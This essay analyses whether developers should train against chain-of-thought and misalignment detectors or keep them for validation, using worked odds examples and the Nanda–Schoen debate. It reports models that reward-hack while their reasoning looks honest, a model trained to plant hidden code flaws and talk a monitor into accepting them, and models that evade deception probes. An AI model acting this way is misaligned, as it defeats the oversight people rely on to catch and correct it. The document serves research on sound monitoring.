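A reasoning monitor's error rates may change even if developers reward only the output and not the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces that kind of reasoning.

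A KL penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described a genuine attempt at the task. The penalty keeps the text close to what the starting model would have written, and the starting model's reasoning was probably about solving the task.

Developers also make mistakes about what information the reward function receives. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed for a long time. Exposure does not always change the reasoning, but a developer who plans to rely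 on a reasoning monitor needs to check whether exposure occurred.

### Choosing between finished models

In the March 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott argued that developers should keep a misalignment detector out of training and use it to choose between finished models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells the post's central example. A developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

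Out of 1,000 finished models, 100 are aligned and 90 of these pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In odds, the calculation is

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

which here is 1/9 × 0.90/0.10 = 1.

Now suppose the developer trains every model with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so that a small change to any misaligned model that fails would make it pass while leaving it misaligned. Training makes that change, and all 1,000 models pass. Only 100 of them are aligned, so a model that passes still has a 10% chance of being aligned. The test had the same error rates in both cases until the models were trained with the penalty.

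#### How much a pass is worth

The 50% depends on the share of candidates that are aligned to begin with:

| Share of candidates aligned | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Candidates needed per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 2 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 8% | 9.3 |

If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Selection cannot make up for training methods that almost never work. It is also expensive, because each candidate frontier model requires a full training run.

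The example treats the candidates as independent draws, but real candidates come from the same company and share most of their training data and methods. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the developer's ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model tested passes, its chance of being aligned is still 50%. But a developer who keeps training models until one passes will eventually get a pass even if none of the ideas work, so the model that passes has only a 35% chance of being aligned. If ten models failed before it, the chance is 19%, because a long run of failures is evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also report how many candidates failed.

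Selection can also turn into training. When a model fails the test, developers are more likely to adjust it and test it again than to discard it and start on an unrelated idea. Suppose each adjustment leaves a misaligned model misaligned but gives it another, independent 10% chance of passing. With three attempts per candidate, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 29%. With ten attempts it falls to 15%, not much better than the 10% that results from training against the test.

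#### When the held-out detector shares the training detector's errors

A developer with two detectors could train against detector A and keep detector B for the final test. Suppose each has the error rates in MacDermott's example, and training against A leaves 10% of models aligned but teaches all the misaligned ones to pass A. The value of B then depends on how often it passes the misaligned models that A misses:

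| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Chance that a model passing B is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 50% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

B's overall accuracy before training is the same in every row. Language-model judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a second judge model may be a poor choice for B even if it scores well on a benchmark. A developer can measure this overlap by training a small model against A and checking how much worse B becomes at catching the remaining misconduct.

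### Which detectors to hold back

MacDermott's example assumes that training against a detector never makes a model better aligned. Neel Nanda is more open to such training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, such as a human rating or a judge model's score, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as proxies but not internal activity. On this view, every developer already trains against some detectors and has to decide which ones to keep out of training.

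Suppose detectors A and B make independent errors, and 10% of models turn out aligned when the developer trains against neither. If the developer accepts only a model that passes both, the odds formula gives that model a 90% chance of being aligned, but the developer has to train about 11 models to find one. Now suppose that training against A raises the aligned share to 40%, and every misaligned model learns to pass A. A model that then passes B has an 86% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs to train only 2.4 models on average to find one. A developer with the budget for only two or three training runs would reasonably prefer to train against A.

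Training against A improves the final odds only if it multiplies the odds of alignment by more than nine, the factor A would contribute as a test. In the example, training multiplies them by six. Nobody has measured the training factor for a frontier model. The lie-detector experiments suggest that it varies widely, since training made models honest when the detector was sensitive and the KL penalty was strong, and made them evasive otherwise.

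An experiment by Anthropic supports training against several detectors at once. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes training Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to persuade the monitor that the flaw was harmless. When the researchers trained against both monitors together, the model could not use reasoning to insert more flaws without alerting the second monitor. However, much more capable models now exist, and they might find a way past both.

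Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that the central issue is whether a held-out detector remains. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning that led to them, and then the model's internal activity. If the developer trains on the internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to disguise that activity, and the developer has nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to use any technique that works until somebody proves that it hides misconduct, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the technique's critics.

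Nanda answers that many kinds of detector can be built on a model's internal activity. If a linear probe stops working, a nonlinear one may still work, and so may a probe for a different concept. Nanda is more worried about methods that retrain the probe every hundred steps or so during training. A model trained against a frozen probe only has to evade that probe, so a new one trained afterwards will probably work. If the probe keeps adapting, the model may end up with no representation that any probe can read.

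The essay favours training against a varied set of detectors and holding some back, but its author would accept held-out detectors that resemble the training ones if this allowed better training. If B misses half of what A misses, a pass on B raises the chance of alignment from 10% to only 17%, as the previous table shows, so the better training would have to make up for the weaker test. Schoen's position is stronger for traits such as strategic deception, where a developer has few other ways to find out that training has failed. Careful readers can recognise flattery in the text, so people can serve as the held-out detector for it.

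### Designing the test

A sound test starts with a held-out detector that looks at a different kind of evidence from the training detector. In the experiment with the evasive programming model, the monitor read the reasoning while the hidden tests ran the code, so disguised reasoning could not affect the test results. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, models trained against a deception probe evaded it in two ways. Some models' internal activity changed so that the probe no longer responded, while others wrote outputs that presented the cheating as justified. Hidden tests would catch both kinds, whereas a new probe might catch the first but could well miss the second, because the model's internal activity may resemble that of a model giving an honest explanation.

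The developer also has to avoid using the held-out detector's results to make training decisions. Each time a team adjusts the model in response to a failure the detector found, the detector becomes a little more like a training signal. The developer can use the detector only once, on the final model, or split the test prompts and give the training team results from only one part.

The test prompts matter as much as the detector. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a model which can distinguish alignment training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. Such a model would pass a test that resembles that training. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a set-up with separate training and test environments, in which the reinforcement learning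 rewards only actions, not reasoning. Prompts from real use are safer still, because they test the model in the setting where the trait would do harm.

The test also requires a fresh validation sample from the trained model. Random responses from each version allow a further comparison that does not use the detector. About 280 from each give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in flattery from 10% to 4%. The readers should not know which version wrote which response, since they might otherwise overlook borderline flattery from the model they expect to be better, making their errors differ between the versions.

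The test needs to compare at least three versions of the model: one before training, one trained against the detector, and a control given the same training without the detector. Without the control, a developer cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the rest of the training, which is why the cause of the 26% rise in Google's run is uncertain. The developer should report the flag rate, sensitivity, specificity and estimated prevalence for each version, with confidence intervals.

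Each arm also needs a measure of how well the model does its job. Anwar and colleagues got the lowest rate of cheating, 10.7%, when they trained without a limit on changes to answers. But that model solved only 20.7% of the tasks, and about two thirds of its programs failed without cheating.
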